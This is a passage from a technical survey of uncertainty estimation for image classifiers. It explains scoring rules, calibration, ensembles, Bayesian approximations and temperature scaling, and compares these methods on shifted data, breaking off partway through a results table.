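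In the example, the first network gave the true label a probability of 0.9 six times and 0.1 four times, so its log loss is −(6 ln 0.9 + 4 ln 0.1)/10, or about 0.98. For the second network it is −(6 ln 0.6 + 4 ln 0.4)/10, or about 0.67.

| | Confidence 0.9 | Confidence 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Calibration error | 0.3 | 0 |
| Log loss | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| Brier score | 0.33 | 0.24 |

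The two networks have the same accuracy. A network that always reported 50% for both classes would give no information about the label, and would have a log loss of 0.69 and a Brier score of 0.25. The overconfident network's probabilities score worse than this on both measures, even though its labels are right more often than chance.

A scoring rule is proper if nobody can improve their expected score by reporting something other than the true probability. Suppose an image belongs to class 1 with probability p, and the network reports q. With two classes, the expected Brier score is

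p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is lowest when q equals p. The log loss also has its minimum there. The plain absolute error |t − q| is not proper. If p is 0.6, its expected value is 0.48 for an honest report of 0.6 but only 0.40 for a report of 1, so it rewards overconfidence.

Calibration error, the gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, is not a proper scoring rule, and a useless network can get a perfect score. Suppose 10% of a hospital's scans show a tumour, and a network reports a 10% chance of tumour for every scan. It always predicts "healthy" with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, so its calibration error is 0, even though it can't tell which patients have tumours. A second network classifies every scan correctly, but with only 80% confidence. Its calibration error is 0.2, although it is more useful for diagnosis.

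The Brier score ranks these networks correctly, giving the first 0.09 and the second 0.04. Ovadia and colleagues describe how the score splits into uncertainty − resolution + reliability. Uncertainty depends only on how common the classes are, and is 0.09 for both networks. Resolution measures how well the predictions separate images with different outcomes. It is 0 for the first network, which always reports the class frequencies, and 0.09 for the second. Reliability is the penalty for poor calibration, and is 0 for the first network and 0.04 for the second.

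Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, conclude from cases like this that developers should use calibration metrics only to find out whether a network needs recalibrating, not to choose between classifiers. This is persuasive for choosing a network, but less so for studying shifted data, where a worse Brier score could mean that the network has become less accurate, more overconfident, or both. The signed calibration error helps to distinguish these possibilities.

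Proper scores also have weaknesses. One wrong answer that gives the true label a probability of 0.0001 adds 9.2 to the total log loss, as much as 87 correct answers at 90% confidence, so a few such images can decide a comparison between networks. The Brier score can be too insensitive to rare events. If a network lowers the probability of a tumour that is present from 1% to 0.01%, the Brier penalty rises only from 0.98 to 1.00, while the log loss doubles.

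### Keeping some predictions and flagging others

Many users would act on the confident predictions and pass the others to a person. For them, researchers report accuracy among the predictions with confidence of at least some threshold τ:

acc(τ) = (correct predictions with confidence ≥ τ) / (all predictions with confidence ≥ τ)

At a threshold of 0.8, the overconfident network in the ten-image example keeps all ten predictions and is 60% accurate, while the other network keeps none. The number of predictions kept therefore matters as much as their accuracy, because a network that keeps only three predictions out of 10,000 is hardly any help, even if all three are right.

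Jaeger and colleagues recommend the area under the risk–coverage curve, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It averages the error rate among the kept predictions as the user keeps more of them, starting with the most confident. If four predictions, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, with an average of about 0.15. The measure includes the network's accuracy. A score based only on how well confidence separates right from wrong answers can improve when a method makes the network worse, if the new errors are easy to detect. The curve depends only on the order of the confidences, so it cannot detect poor calibration.

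For unknown-class data, the usual measure is AUROC, the same quantity as the AUC in the retinal experiment. Here it is the probability that a network is less confident on a random unknown-class image than on a random image of a known class:

AUROC = P(conf(x_unknown) < conf(x_known))

with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

AUROC summarises performance across all possible thresholds, but a working system has to use a single threshold. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025) describes a common alternative, which sets the threshold to accept 95% of known-class images and measures the share of unknown-class images that are also accepted. Neither measure depends on how common unknown classes are, as *OpenworldAUC* (2025) points out for AUROC. This makes results comparable between test sets but can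 mislead a user. For example, if a detector flags 80% of unknown-class images and 5% of the rest, 94% of its flags are correct when half of all images are of unknown classes, but only 14% are correct when one image in 100 is.

AUROC also ignores whether the network classifies the known images correctly. Jaeger and colleagues give the example of a classifier for apes and bears that confidently labels an ordinary bear as an ape. That confidence improves its AUROC, because the bear belongs to a known class. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) gives the theoretical reason. The best possible score for separating known from unknown images is the ratio p_unknown(x)/p_known(x), which compares how likely the image is under each distribution and does not depend on the classifier's errors.

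### Why calibration does not carry over to shifted data

Calibration is measured by averaging over all the images that receive the same confidence, so it depends on the mix of images. Suppose a network is 80% confident on each image in a group, half of them bright and half dim. If it classifies 95% of the bright images and 65% of the dim ones correctly, its overall accuracy is 80% and it looks well calibrated. If a new camera produces only dim images, the network's confidence is still 80% but its accuracy is 65%.

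A developer could correct this by weighting each ordinary image x by p_D′(x)/p_D(x), the ratio of its frequency in the new data to its frequency in the old. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models used as judges, gives two conditions for such reweighting. The probability of each label for a given input must stay the same, and the old data must cover every kind of input in the new data. Artificial fog breaks the second condition if the old data contain no foggy images.

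Moving the cows and camels to a zoo breaks the first condition, because grass no longer makes "cow" more likely. Network g, which uses only the background, could assign 95% confidence to its answer for every photograph and be perfectly calibrated on the training distribution. In the zoo, the backgrounds are still as clearly grass or sand, so its confidence stays at 95%, but it is right only half the time, a calibration error of 0.45. Network f, which uses only shape, could also assign 95% confidence to every answer and would remain perfectly calibrated in the zoo. Both networks are equally well calibrated on ordinary images, so the developer could not have predicted g's failure from its calibration or test accuracy on those images.

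Recalibrating on ordinary images doesn't solve this. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), temperature scaling, a common recalibration method, left one network's calibration error at about 0.40 on cloudy satellite images because the adjustment had used only clean images. Roschewitz and colleagues compared calibration methods on eight tasks with realistic shifts. On five of them, networks trained from scratch that were better calibrated on shifted data tended to be worse calibrated on the ordinary test set. Choosing the network with the best calibration on the ordinary test set could therefore mean choosing one that is worse calibrated at a new hospital.

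### Matching the score to the decision

Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that a score should rank networks by how useful they are for the decisions people make with them. Suppose a doctor has to decide which patients to recall after a scan. If a false alarm costs C_FP and a missed tumour costs C_FN, recalling a patient is worthwhile when the probability of tumour exceeds

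c = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed tumour is nine times as costly as a false alarm, c is 0.1.

Suppose 100 scans include ten tumours. The first network reports a tumour probability of 100% for eight of the scans with tumours and 2% for all other scans. The second reports 50% for 20 scans, which include all ten with tumours, and 0% for the rest. If a doctor recalls every patient whose scan scores above 10%, the doctor misses two tumours with the first network and recalls ten healthy patients with the second.

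| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98% | 90% |
| Calibration error | 0.002 | 0 |
| Log loss | 0.096 | 0.139 |
| Brier score | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| Cost, in false alarms | 18 | 10 |

The first network does better on accuracy and both proper scores, but the second is better for this doctor. If a missed tumour were only three times as bad as a false alarm, the first would be better, with a loss of 6 against 10.

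Proper scores can give the wrong answer here because they average over many possible values of c. Scale the costs so that a false alarm costs c and a missed tumour 1 − c. A doctor misses a tumour with reported probability f whenever c is at least f, so with a weight π(c) on each value of c, the average cost is

∫ (1 − c) π(c) dc, from c = f to c = 1

Let f be the probability the network gives the correct class, and let c set how much each of the two types of error counts. A constant weight of 2 across all values of c gives (1 − f)², the Brier score. A weight of 1/(c(1 − c)) gives −ln f, the log loss, which puts very large weight on values of c where one type of error counts for almost nothing. Accuracy puts all the weight on c = 0.5, where both types count equally. Schneider and colleagues prove that no choice of weights produces the expected calibration error, because the effect of one prediction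 depends on the others in its bin.

They call all three weightings "pathological", which seems harsh for the Brier score, since it merely weights every value of c equally. They propose stating the weights openly, and their default for yes-or-no decisions peaks at c = 0.1. The two networks in the table score almost the same under that default, because it also gives weight to larger values of c. A hospital that knows its own costs should use those instead of the default.

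The experiments, which used tables of measurements rather than photographs, give the proposal only moderate support. On five small datasets, the new score agreed best with the losses from yes-or-no decisions, but it was built from the same assumptions as those losses. In a more independent test on wind-power trading, the proposed scores had a median rank correlation of only 0.16 with the payoff, and the correlation was negative in some of the resampled data. With more than two classes, the Brier score did about as well as the new one.

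Paplhám and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with images. They compared 14 methods on datasets that include CIFAR-10 images labelled by many people. The multiple labels let them estimate how much of a network's error a better network could avoid. Some methods ranked near the top for detecting unfamiliar images and near the bottom for identifying avoidable error, or the reverse. On the CIFAR-10 images, each task's ranking was stable across random seeds, so chance does not explain the disagreement between rankings.

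## How uncertainty-aware networks form their predictions

A baseline network makes every prediction with one setting of its weights, although many other settings would fit the training images about as well. Most uncertainty-aware networks average predictions made with several settings, and a few instead estimate in one pass how unfamiliar an image is.

### The Bayesian model average

Bayesian statistics describes an ideal version of this averaging. The developer first chooses a prior p(w), which states how plausible each weight setting w is before training. A common choice is a separate bell curve centred on zero for every weight. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the fit to the training data:

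p(w | data) ∝ p(data | w) · p(w)

The result is the posterior, which is high for settings that fit the training labels well and were plausible beforehand. The Bayesian model average weights each setting's prediction for a new image x by its posterior probability:

p(y | x, data) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | data) dw

*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) treats a baseline network as a crude approximation to an average of predictions over all weight settings, weighted by their posterior probability. The baseline network puts all of that probability on one setting. This does little harm if the data nearly determine the weights, or if all plausible settings make similar predictions. Wilson and Izmailov argue that modern networks are usually underspecified by the data, and that averaging should improve accuracy and calibration most when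 they are.

Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a network with millions of weights, so most methods average the network's predictions over a handful of weight settings. The methods differ mainly in how they find those settings.

### Averaging several networks

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed the most direct method, which is to train several networks, five by default, on the same images and average their probabilities for each new image. Each network starts from different random weights and is trained on the images in a different random order. Giving each network a random resample of the training data as well made the results worse. A resample of the same size contains only about 63% of the distinct images.

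Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian averaging, whereas Wilson and Izmailov regard them as an approximation to it. The cow-and-camel example shows how the two methods can differ. Suppose that network f, which uses shape, and network g, which uses background, are the only candidates, and that each always gives its answer a probability of 95%. If f is right on 951 of 1,000 training photographs and g on 949, the labels are (0.95/0.05)² = 361 times as probable under f as under g. This difference of two photographs would lead a Bayesian who started with equal odds to give f 99.7% of the weight, while a deep ensemble would still weight f and g equally. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues describe Bayesian averaging as a soft way of selecting one model and ensembling as a way of combining models, which they expect to work better when no candidate is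 exactly right.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off some units for each image, and developers normally stop using it once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. They run the same image through the network several times, with different units switched off each time, and average the results. The network doesn't change, so the method works on any network already trained with dropout.

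Gal and Ghahramani proved that dropout training approximates Bayesian inference in a probabilistic model called a deep Gaussian process. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues find this Bayesian interpretation less plausible when the developer hasn't tuned the dropout rate on the training data, because a true posterior depends on those data. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) also point out in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that the dropout rate controls both how strongly dropout regularises the network and how large its uncertainty estimates are, so a developer can't adjust one without changing the other.

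BatchEnsemble makes the members of an ensemble share most of their weights. If a layer's shared weights form an m × n matrix W, member i uses

Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢsᵢᵀ)

where rᵢ and sᵢ are two short lists of learned numbers, and ∘ multiplies matching entries. In effect, each member rescales the rows and columns of W. Four separate 512 × 512 layers have 1,048,576 weights. Four BatchEnsemble members have 262,144 shared weights and 4,096 of their own, only 1.6% more than a single network. They can also process an image together in one batch.

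### Learning how far each weight can vary

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q and fits q during training. The best-known version is Bayes by Backprop, introduced in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015). It learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every weight. Each training step draws random weights from these distributions, measures the loss and adjusts μ and σ to reduce

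−E_q[ln p(data | w)] + KL(q(w) ‖ p(w))

The first term of the loss is small when the sampled networks fit the labels. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much q, the learned distribution over weights, differs from the prior. At prediction time, the method draws several sets of weights from q and averages the probabilities they produce.

Gal and Ghahramani object that this doubles the number of parameters and slows training without improving on existing techniques. Their own method was one of those techniques, but Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) also note, in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, that variational inference is hard to train on large residual networks.

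Maddox and colleagues proposed SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian), which obtains the spread of the weights from ordinary training. It works as follows:

1. Start from a trained network and continue training with a constant learning rate, high enough that the weights keep moving.
2. At regular intervals, such as once per epoch, update the running average of each weight and of its square. Also store how far all the weights are from their current average, and keep the last K of these records.
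3. Fit a bell curve to the weights. Half of its covariance comes from the separate variances and half from the K records, which show how weights move together.
4. For prediction, draw several sets of weights, recompute the batch normalisation averages for each set, and average the predictions.

For example, if one weight takes the values 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0, its average is 1.0 and the average of its squared values is 1.02. Its variance is therefore 1.02 − 1.0² = 0.02, and its standard deviation is about 0.14.

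Last-layer Laplace approximation needs no further training of the network. It keeps the earlier layers fixed and places a bell curve around the trained weights of the last layer. The curve is narrow in directions where a small change in the weights would sharply increase the training loss. For a single weight, the variance is one divided by the curvature of the total loss, so a curvature of 25 gives a standard deviation of 0.2 and one of 0.25 gives a standard deviation of 2.

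Uncertain weights make the class scores uncertain too. With two classes, let μ be the average lead of the first class's score over the second's, and s the standard deviation of that lead. A standard approximation for the first class's averaged probability is

1 / (1 + exp(−μ/√(1 + πs²/8)))

A lead of 3 gives 95% confidence if s is 0, but only 75% if s is 4. This method's weakness is that it treats the features from the earlier layers as certain. If those layers discard the detail that makes an image unfamiliar, the last layer can't recover it.

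### Estimating uncertainty in one pass

SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) is designed to stop the earlier layers from discarding that detail. Suppose a residual block computes x + g(x), and g multiplies the distance between any two inputs by at most c, where c is below 1. The outputs are then at least 1 − c times as far apart as the inputs, so two different images can't end up with the same features. Spectral normalisation keeps c small by limiting the layer's weights. SNGP also replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty about its scores increases away from the training data. It then lowers its confidence with a formula like the one for two classes. Gillis and Trappenberg rate SNGP among the strongest methods that use a single network, but it doesn't represent the differences between separate solutions that fit equally well.

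*Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (Yoon and Kim, 2025) describes the standard evidential network, which outputs a non-negative amount of evidence eₖ for each class k. The values αₖ = 1 + eₖ define a Dirichlet distribution over possible lists of class probabilities. The predicted probability of class k is αₖ/Σⱼαⱼ.

With two classes, α values of 2 and 2 give each class a probability of 50%, and so do values of 200 and 200. But the standard deviation of that probability is 0.22 in the first case and 0.025 in the second. In the first case the network has little evidence about the image, whereas in the second it has a lot of evidence that the image is ambiguous. A softmax output of 50% doesn't distinguish these cases. The training loss penalises squared error in the class probabilities and any evidence for wrong classes.

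Standard evidential networks don't always separate ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones. Yoon and Kim trained one on clear and ambiguous handwritten digits and tested it on pictures of clothing. Its uncertainty about the clothing overlapped heavily with its uncertainty about the ambiguous digits. Their own version, which predicts a mixture of Dirichlet distributions, separated the two groups better. A more basic problem is that the evidence may not measure what it should. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Faza and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 comparison in which evidential networks' confidence bounds differed substantially from the variation that resampling the training data produces.

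| Method | Training | Prediction for one image | Stored parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline network | One run | One pass | One set |
| Deep ensemble of five | Five runs | Five passes | Five sets |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One run with dropout | Several random passes | One set |
| BatchEnsemble | One run for all members | All members in one batch | Slightly more than one set |
| Variational inference | One slower run | Several passes with random weights | Two sets |
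| SWAG | One run plus extra epochs | Several passes with random weights | K + 2 sets |
| Last-layer Laplace | One run, then a fit to the last layer | One pass, or several samples of the last layer | One set plus the last layer's covariance |
| SNGP | One run with constrained layers | One pass | About one set |
| Evidential network | One run with a different loss | One pass | One set |

### Temperature scaling

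Temperature scaling adjusts a network's confidence after training. The developer divides every class score by one positive number T before applying softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

and chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out images. With T set to 2, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 instead of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Dividing all the scores by the same positive number can't change which class the network chooses. The division keeps the scores in the same order, as does the exponential function, so the highest score still gets the highest probability. Accuracy therefore stays the same on every dataset.

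Temperature scaling also applies the same temperature to every image. If a foggy photograph and a clear one produce the same scores, they still have the same confidence after scaling. It can correct a network that is generally overconfident, but it adds no information about which images are unfamiliar.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose the three members of an ensemble give class A probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7, and there is only one other class. The average is 0.6, so the ensemble chooses A with 60% confidence. Entropy measures the uncertainty in a list of probabilities:

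H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

The entropy of a prediction is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when the classes are equally likely. For two classes, the maximum is ln 2, or 0.69 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms).

| | Probability of A | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| First member | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| Second member | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Third member | 0.7 | 0.61 |
| Average of the three entropies | | 0.48 |
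| Ensemble | 0.6 | 0.67 |

The ensemble's entropy is 0.67 nats, of which 0.48 is the members' average uncertainty and 0.19 comes from their disagreement. If all three members had given A a probability of 0.6, the ensemble's prediction and total entropy would have been the same, but the disagreement would have been zero.

Researchers estimate aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data themselves, by averaging the entropies of the ensemble members' predictions. For example, a 32-pixel picture may be too coarse to tell a cat from a dog, however many training images the network has seen. Researchers use the members' disagreement to estimate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which weights are right. This uncertainty should shrink as training data accumulate.

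Gillis and Trappenberg stress that this split is a modelling convention. Uncertainty caused by an image's low resolution is aleatoric for a network that only receives 32-pixel images, but a sharper camera would remove it. The estimates also depend on the ensemble's members. If every member has learned the same wrong rule, their disagreement is zero even though the ensemble has little basis for its prediction.

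### The case for averaging on shifted data

Seligmann and colleagues give the usual argument for Bayesian methods in brief: different explanations of the training data will disagree on unfamiliar images, so their average will have low confidence there. The argument has four premises:

1. The members fit the training data about equally well.
2. They make different predictions where the training data leave the answer open.
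3. Their errors are at least partly independent.
4. Their disagreement lowers the ensemble's confidence.

Networks f and g satisfy all four when the cows and camels move to a zoo. When shape and background agree, the average of the two networks is 95% confident, like each network alone, and it is right 95% of the time. In the half of the zoo photographs where shape and background conflict, the average gives each class 50%, and a random choice is right half the time. The ensemble's confidence matches its accuracy in both cases, so it is perfectly calibrated, unlike g alone. Across all the zoo photographs, its accuracy and mean confidence are both 72.5%.

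The same ensemble is less well calibrated on ordinary photographs, where its accuracy is 95% but its mean confidence is 91%. Averaging protects a developer who can't tell f from g, but a developer who happened to choose f would get much higher accuracy in the zoo, where f alone still scores 95%.

Part of the argument holds for any ensemble and any images. The ensemble's confidence can never exceed its members' mean confidence, because the highest value of an average is at most the average of the highest values. In the three-member example, the members' confidences are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, with a mean of 0.8, while the ensemble's is 0.6. The ensemble's log loss also can't exceed the members' average log loss. If the true class is A, the members' losses are 0.11, 1.61 and 0.36, with an average of 0.69, and the ensemble's loss is 0.51. However, individual members can still have a lower loss than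 the ensemble, as the first and third do here.

Combining networks by majority vote is not guaranteed to improve accuracy. If three networks are each right on 80% of two-class images and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right on 89.6%. If they always fail on the same images, the vote is right on only 80%. If a shift lowers each network's accuracy to 40% and their errors are independent, the vote is right on only 35.2%.

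### Members that make the same mistakes

The second and third premises fail when every member of the ensemble learns the same shortcut. An ensemble of five networks like g would be as overconfident in the zoo as g alone, and adding more members would not reduce that overconfidence.

Networks trained from different seeds disagree, especially on shifted data, but they also share many errors. Wang, Faza and colleagues argue that disagreement between seeds mainly reflects randomness in training and doesn't capture more important sources of uncertainty, such as a possible shift. They therefore train each ensemble member on a different share of every batch, from the hardest half of the images to all of them. Their ensembles detected unknown-class images better than ordinary deep ensembles did, which suggests that changing only the seed leaves out some useful variety. One risk is that many of the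 hardest training images may be mislabelled.

Methods that need less computation often produce ensemble members that are more alike. Gillis and Trappenberg attribute this to the shape of the training loss, which has many separate low regions. Networks with different seeds usually end up in different regions, while dropout, SWAG and the usual forms of variational inference sample around a single one. Wilson and Izmailov's remedy, MultiSWAG, applies SWAG to several separately trained networks.

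In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. They measured how much the ensemble members' predictions differed using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if all members give the same probabilities.

| Method | Ordinary test images | Severely corrupted images | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.176 | 0.277 |
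| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.022 | 0.088 | 0.122 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.010 |

The deep ensemble's disagreement rises nearly fivefold on corrupted images and more than sevenfold on house numbers, as expected from the second premise. BatchEnsemble's disagreement also rises, but stays too small to affect the averaged probabilities much. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits with a fully connected network, Zamyatin and colleagues found that the members had almost identical weights and hardly ever predicted different labels.

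Zamyatin and colleagues also prove that BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishingly small part of the weight combinations that separate networks can reach. By itself, this is weak evidence that BatchEnsemble's members behave alike, because the same is true of any method with fewer parameters, including methods whose members behave very differently. The measurements of disagreement between members are more convincing, but they come from fairly short training runs of 75 epochs. BatchEnsemble's inventors reported better results with larger networks trained for 250 to 375 epochs, and Zamyatin and colleagues haven't measured disagreement in that setting.

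### Fixed confidence far from the training data

Even an ensemble whose members differ may not become less confident as images become less like the training data. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2021) proves a result of this kind for networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides its possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its scores are straight-line functions of the input. If one input value keeps increasing, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves.

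Suppose that in this last region, the scores of two classes are 2x + 1 and x + 3. The first class leads by x − 2, so its probability is 95% at x = 5 and 99.995% at x = 12. The network's confidence keeps rising as the input moves away from the training data. An ensemble doesn't remove the problem. If three of its five members give one class a probability approaching 100% and the other two do the same for another class, the ensemble's confidence approaches 60%. If all five favour the same class, it approaches 100%. Ulmer and Cinà prove that the entropy and disagreement measures also approach fixed values.

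A Bayesian last layer can at least keep this limit below 100%, because the uncertainty in the scores grows with the scores. If the lead μ and its standard deviation s stay equal as they grow, the two-class formula levels off at about 83%.

The theorem requires every class score to depend on the increasing input value in the last region, and it applies as that value grows without limit. Pixel values have a maximum, and fog moves them towards grey, so a photograph may never come near the limit. In experiments on two-dimensional points, Ulmer and Cinà found large areas of constant confidence beyond the training data. One ensemble, whose training encouraged its members to differ, largely avoided this.

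The result is therefore more a warning about images than a prediction, but there is evidence of misplaced confidence in practice. In Valdenegro-Toro's (2026) lecture notes, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a Monte Carlo dropout network trained on handwritten digits is very certain about some pictures of clothing and very uncertain about some ordinary digits.

### When exact averaging does worse than one network

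Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, found that averaging over a closer approximation to the true posterior gave worse predictions on many kinds of shifted data, although it might be expected to give better ones. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that comes much closer to the true posterior than dropout or variational inference but requires far more computation. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the Bayesian average of a ResNet-20 was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than a single network trained in the usual way. On the most heavily pixelated images, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the single network.

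The cause is easiest to see in MNIST's handwritten digits, where the pixels near the border are black in every training image. Black has the value 0, so a fully connected network multiplies each border pixel's weights by 0. These weights have no effect on the fit to the training data, so Bayes' rule leaves their distribution unchanged from the prior, and every sampled network has random weights on the border. Ordinary training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which pushes these weights towards zero.

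The difference in border weights has no effect until noise brightens the border. Suppose 100 border pixels each rise to 0.5 and the prior standard deviation of their weights is 0.2. In every sampled network, each first-layer unit then receives an extra random input with a standard deviation of √100 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1. The single network's units receive almost no extra input because its border weights are close to zero.

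The random inputs don't cancel when averaged over many samples, because the network isn't linear. With no other input, a ReLU unit replaces the negative ones with zero, so its average output is about 0.4 instead of 0. This offset passes through the later layers. In a model linear in its weights, the random contributions would cancel, and the average would match the single model's prediction.

The first premise holds in this case, because all members fit the training data. But fitting the data does not constrain weights that have no effect on predictions for that data. The average covers every setting of those weights, including many that fail as soon as the border changes.

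Convolutional layers share their filters across the image, so they have no separate weights for border pixels, but they have a related problem when all the small patches in the training images follow the same pattern. For example, a filter with weights 1, −2 and 1 gives 0 wherever brightness changes at a steady rate, as in a row with values 3, 4 and 5. If every training patch were like this, the data would not determine how strongly a filter should respond to that combination, and the posterior would again keep the prior's random values. Pixel noise breaks the pattern everywhere, which agrees with Izmailov and colleagues' finding that noise was especially harmful to Bayesian averages, while rotating or shifting the digits did much less damage.

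To test the explanation, the paper changed the prior so that it allows first-layer weights little variation in directions where the training images hardly vary. This improved accuracy on most kinds of shifted data, but on images with altered contrast the Bayesian average was still worse than the single network. The sampling takes so much computation that most of the experiments used small networks, and none used data augmentation. Augmentation that adds noise to the training images would make the border pixels vary, so the failure might be milder in a typical training run.

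Deep ensembles avoid the problem because weight decay pushes each member's unused weights towards zero during training. SWAG and Monte Carlo dropout also start from ordinary training and largely avoid it. This protection depends on weight decay, since without it the unused weights would stay at their random starting values.

These methods therefore do well on shifted data partly because they depart from the exact Bayesian average. Researchers disagree about how closely deep ensembles approximate it. Wilson and Izmailov found that they come closer than standard Bayesian methods do, but Seligmann and colleagues found that several newer methods based on a single solution come closer still. Given Izmailov and colleagues' result, closeness to the exact average is a poor reason to prefer any of these methods for images from a new camera.

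## Baseline and uncertainty-aware networks compared on shifted data

Researchers run several uncertainty-aware networks on the same shifted images to find out which to trust on images from a new camera. In an early large comparison, published in 2019, Ovadia and colleagues compared a baseline network with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference and a deep ensemble of ten networks. They also tested versions of dropout and variational inference applied only to the last layer.

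### Digits, small photographs and ImageNet

In the first experiment, Ovadia and colleagues tested a small convolutional network on MNIST's handwritten digits, rotated or slid sideways by increasing amounts. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on the ordinary test set but by far the best Brier score under strong shift. All the methods lost accuracy at much the same rate, so the difference in Brier score came from their confidence, which was lowest for variational inference.

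Low confidence alone can produce such a reversal. Suppose two networks sort digits into ten classes with equal accuracy. One always assigns 90% probability to its chosen class and the other 50%, and each splits the remainder evenly among the other nine classes. When both are right 98% of the time, their Brier scores are 0.05 and 0.30, so the more confident network does better. These scores, like the others in this comparison, are summed over the classes, not averaged. When a shift lowers both networks' accuracy to 30%, the scores become 1.26 and 0.90. The less confident network now does better, even though its confidence is the same for rotated and upright digits.

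Variational inference also had the highest accuracy on its most confident predictions. This is useful to someone who acts only on those predictions, but lower confidence across all predictions would also raise this accuracy, because fewer doubtful ones would reach the confidence threshold.

Ovadia and colleagues trained ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, then applied 16 corruptions at five severities to each test set, producing 80 altered versions of each. The table summarises the results over those 80 versions, including the lower and upper quartiles.

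| Method | CIFAR-10 calibration error, lower and upper quartile | CIFAR-10 Brier score, median | ImageNet calibration error, lower and upper quartile | ImageNet Brier score, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline network | 0.057, 0.288 | 0.425 | 0.057, 0.164 | 0.733 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022, 0.180 | 0.392 | 0.031, 0.129 | 0.726 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021, 0.174 | 0.349 | 0.017, 0.109 | 0.754 |
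| Deep ensemble of ten | 0.031, 0.110 | 0.299 | 0.022, 0.053 | 0.667 |
| Variational inference | 0.029, 0.187 | 0.363 | not run | not run |
| Variational inference, last layer only | 0.058, 0.275 | 0.431 | 0.065, 0.148 | 0.766 |

The ensemble has the best Brier score on both collections, and its calibration degrades least under the most severe corruptions. Most of its benefit comes from the first five members, though adding more, up to 50, still helps a little.

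Temperature scaling becomes less well calibrated as the corruption gets worse. On CIFAR-10, its lower-quartile calibration error is 0.022, better than the ensemble's 0.031, but its upper quartile is 0.180 against the ensemble's 0.110. Even so, the method is underrated. At the upper quartile on CIFAR-10, the baseline's calibration error is 0.178 higher than the ensemble's, and temperature scaling removes 0.108 of that difference, or about 60%. On ImageNet it removes about a third. It does this with a single number fitted on clean images, which adds almost no computation.

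Ovadia and colleagues conclude that dropout consistently did better than temperature scaling and the last-layer methods. Their figures support this on CIFAR-10 but only partly on ImageNet, where dropout is better calibrated than the baseline but has a worse Brier score (0.754 against 0.733). The two measures can disagree because the Brier score also depends on accuracy.

Variational inference showed the same pattern on CIFAR-10 as on MNIST. Its lower-quartile Brier score was 0.250, slightly worse than the baseline's 0.243, but its upper quartile was 0.604 against 0.747, second only to the ensemble. To get it to train, Ovadia and colleagues removed batch normalisation and changed the activation function, so its network differed slightly from the others. They could not get it to work well on ImageNet, so MNIST was a poor guide to the larger datasets, at least for this method.

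The ensemble did not perform best on every test. Temperature scaling gave the least certain predictions for house numbers. On records of online advertisements, dropout had a better Brier score than the ensemble once Ovadia and colleagues had randomised more than 60% of the categorical entries.

### Four methods on ResNet-18

In January 2026, Zamyatin and colleagues ran a similar experiment with newer code and a larger network. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with five seeds per method, and used four members or four dropout passes for each uncertainty-aware network. The corrupted images came from CIFAR-10-C at its highest severity. AUROC measures how well confidence separates ordinary CIFAR-10 images from SVHN images of house numbers.

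| Method | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, corrupted | Log loss, ordinary and corrupted | Calibration error, corrupted | AUROC, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline network | 94.1% | 55.8% | 0.237, 2.545 | 0.323 | 0.893 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 57.8% | 0.210, 2.054 | 0.251 | 0.884 |
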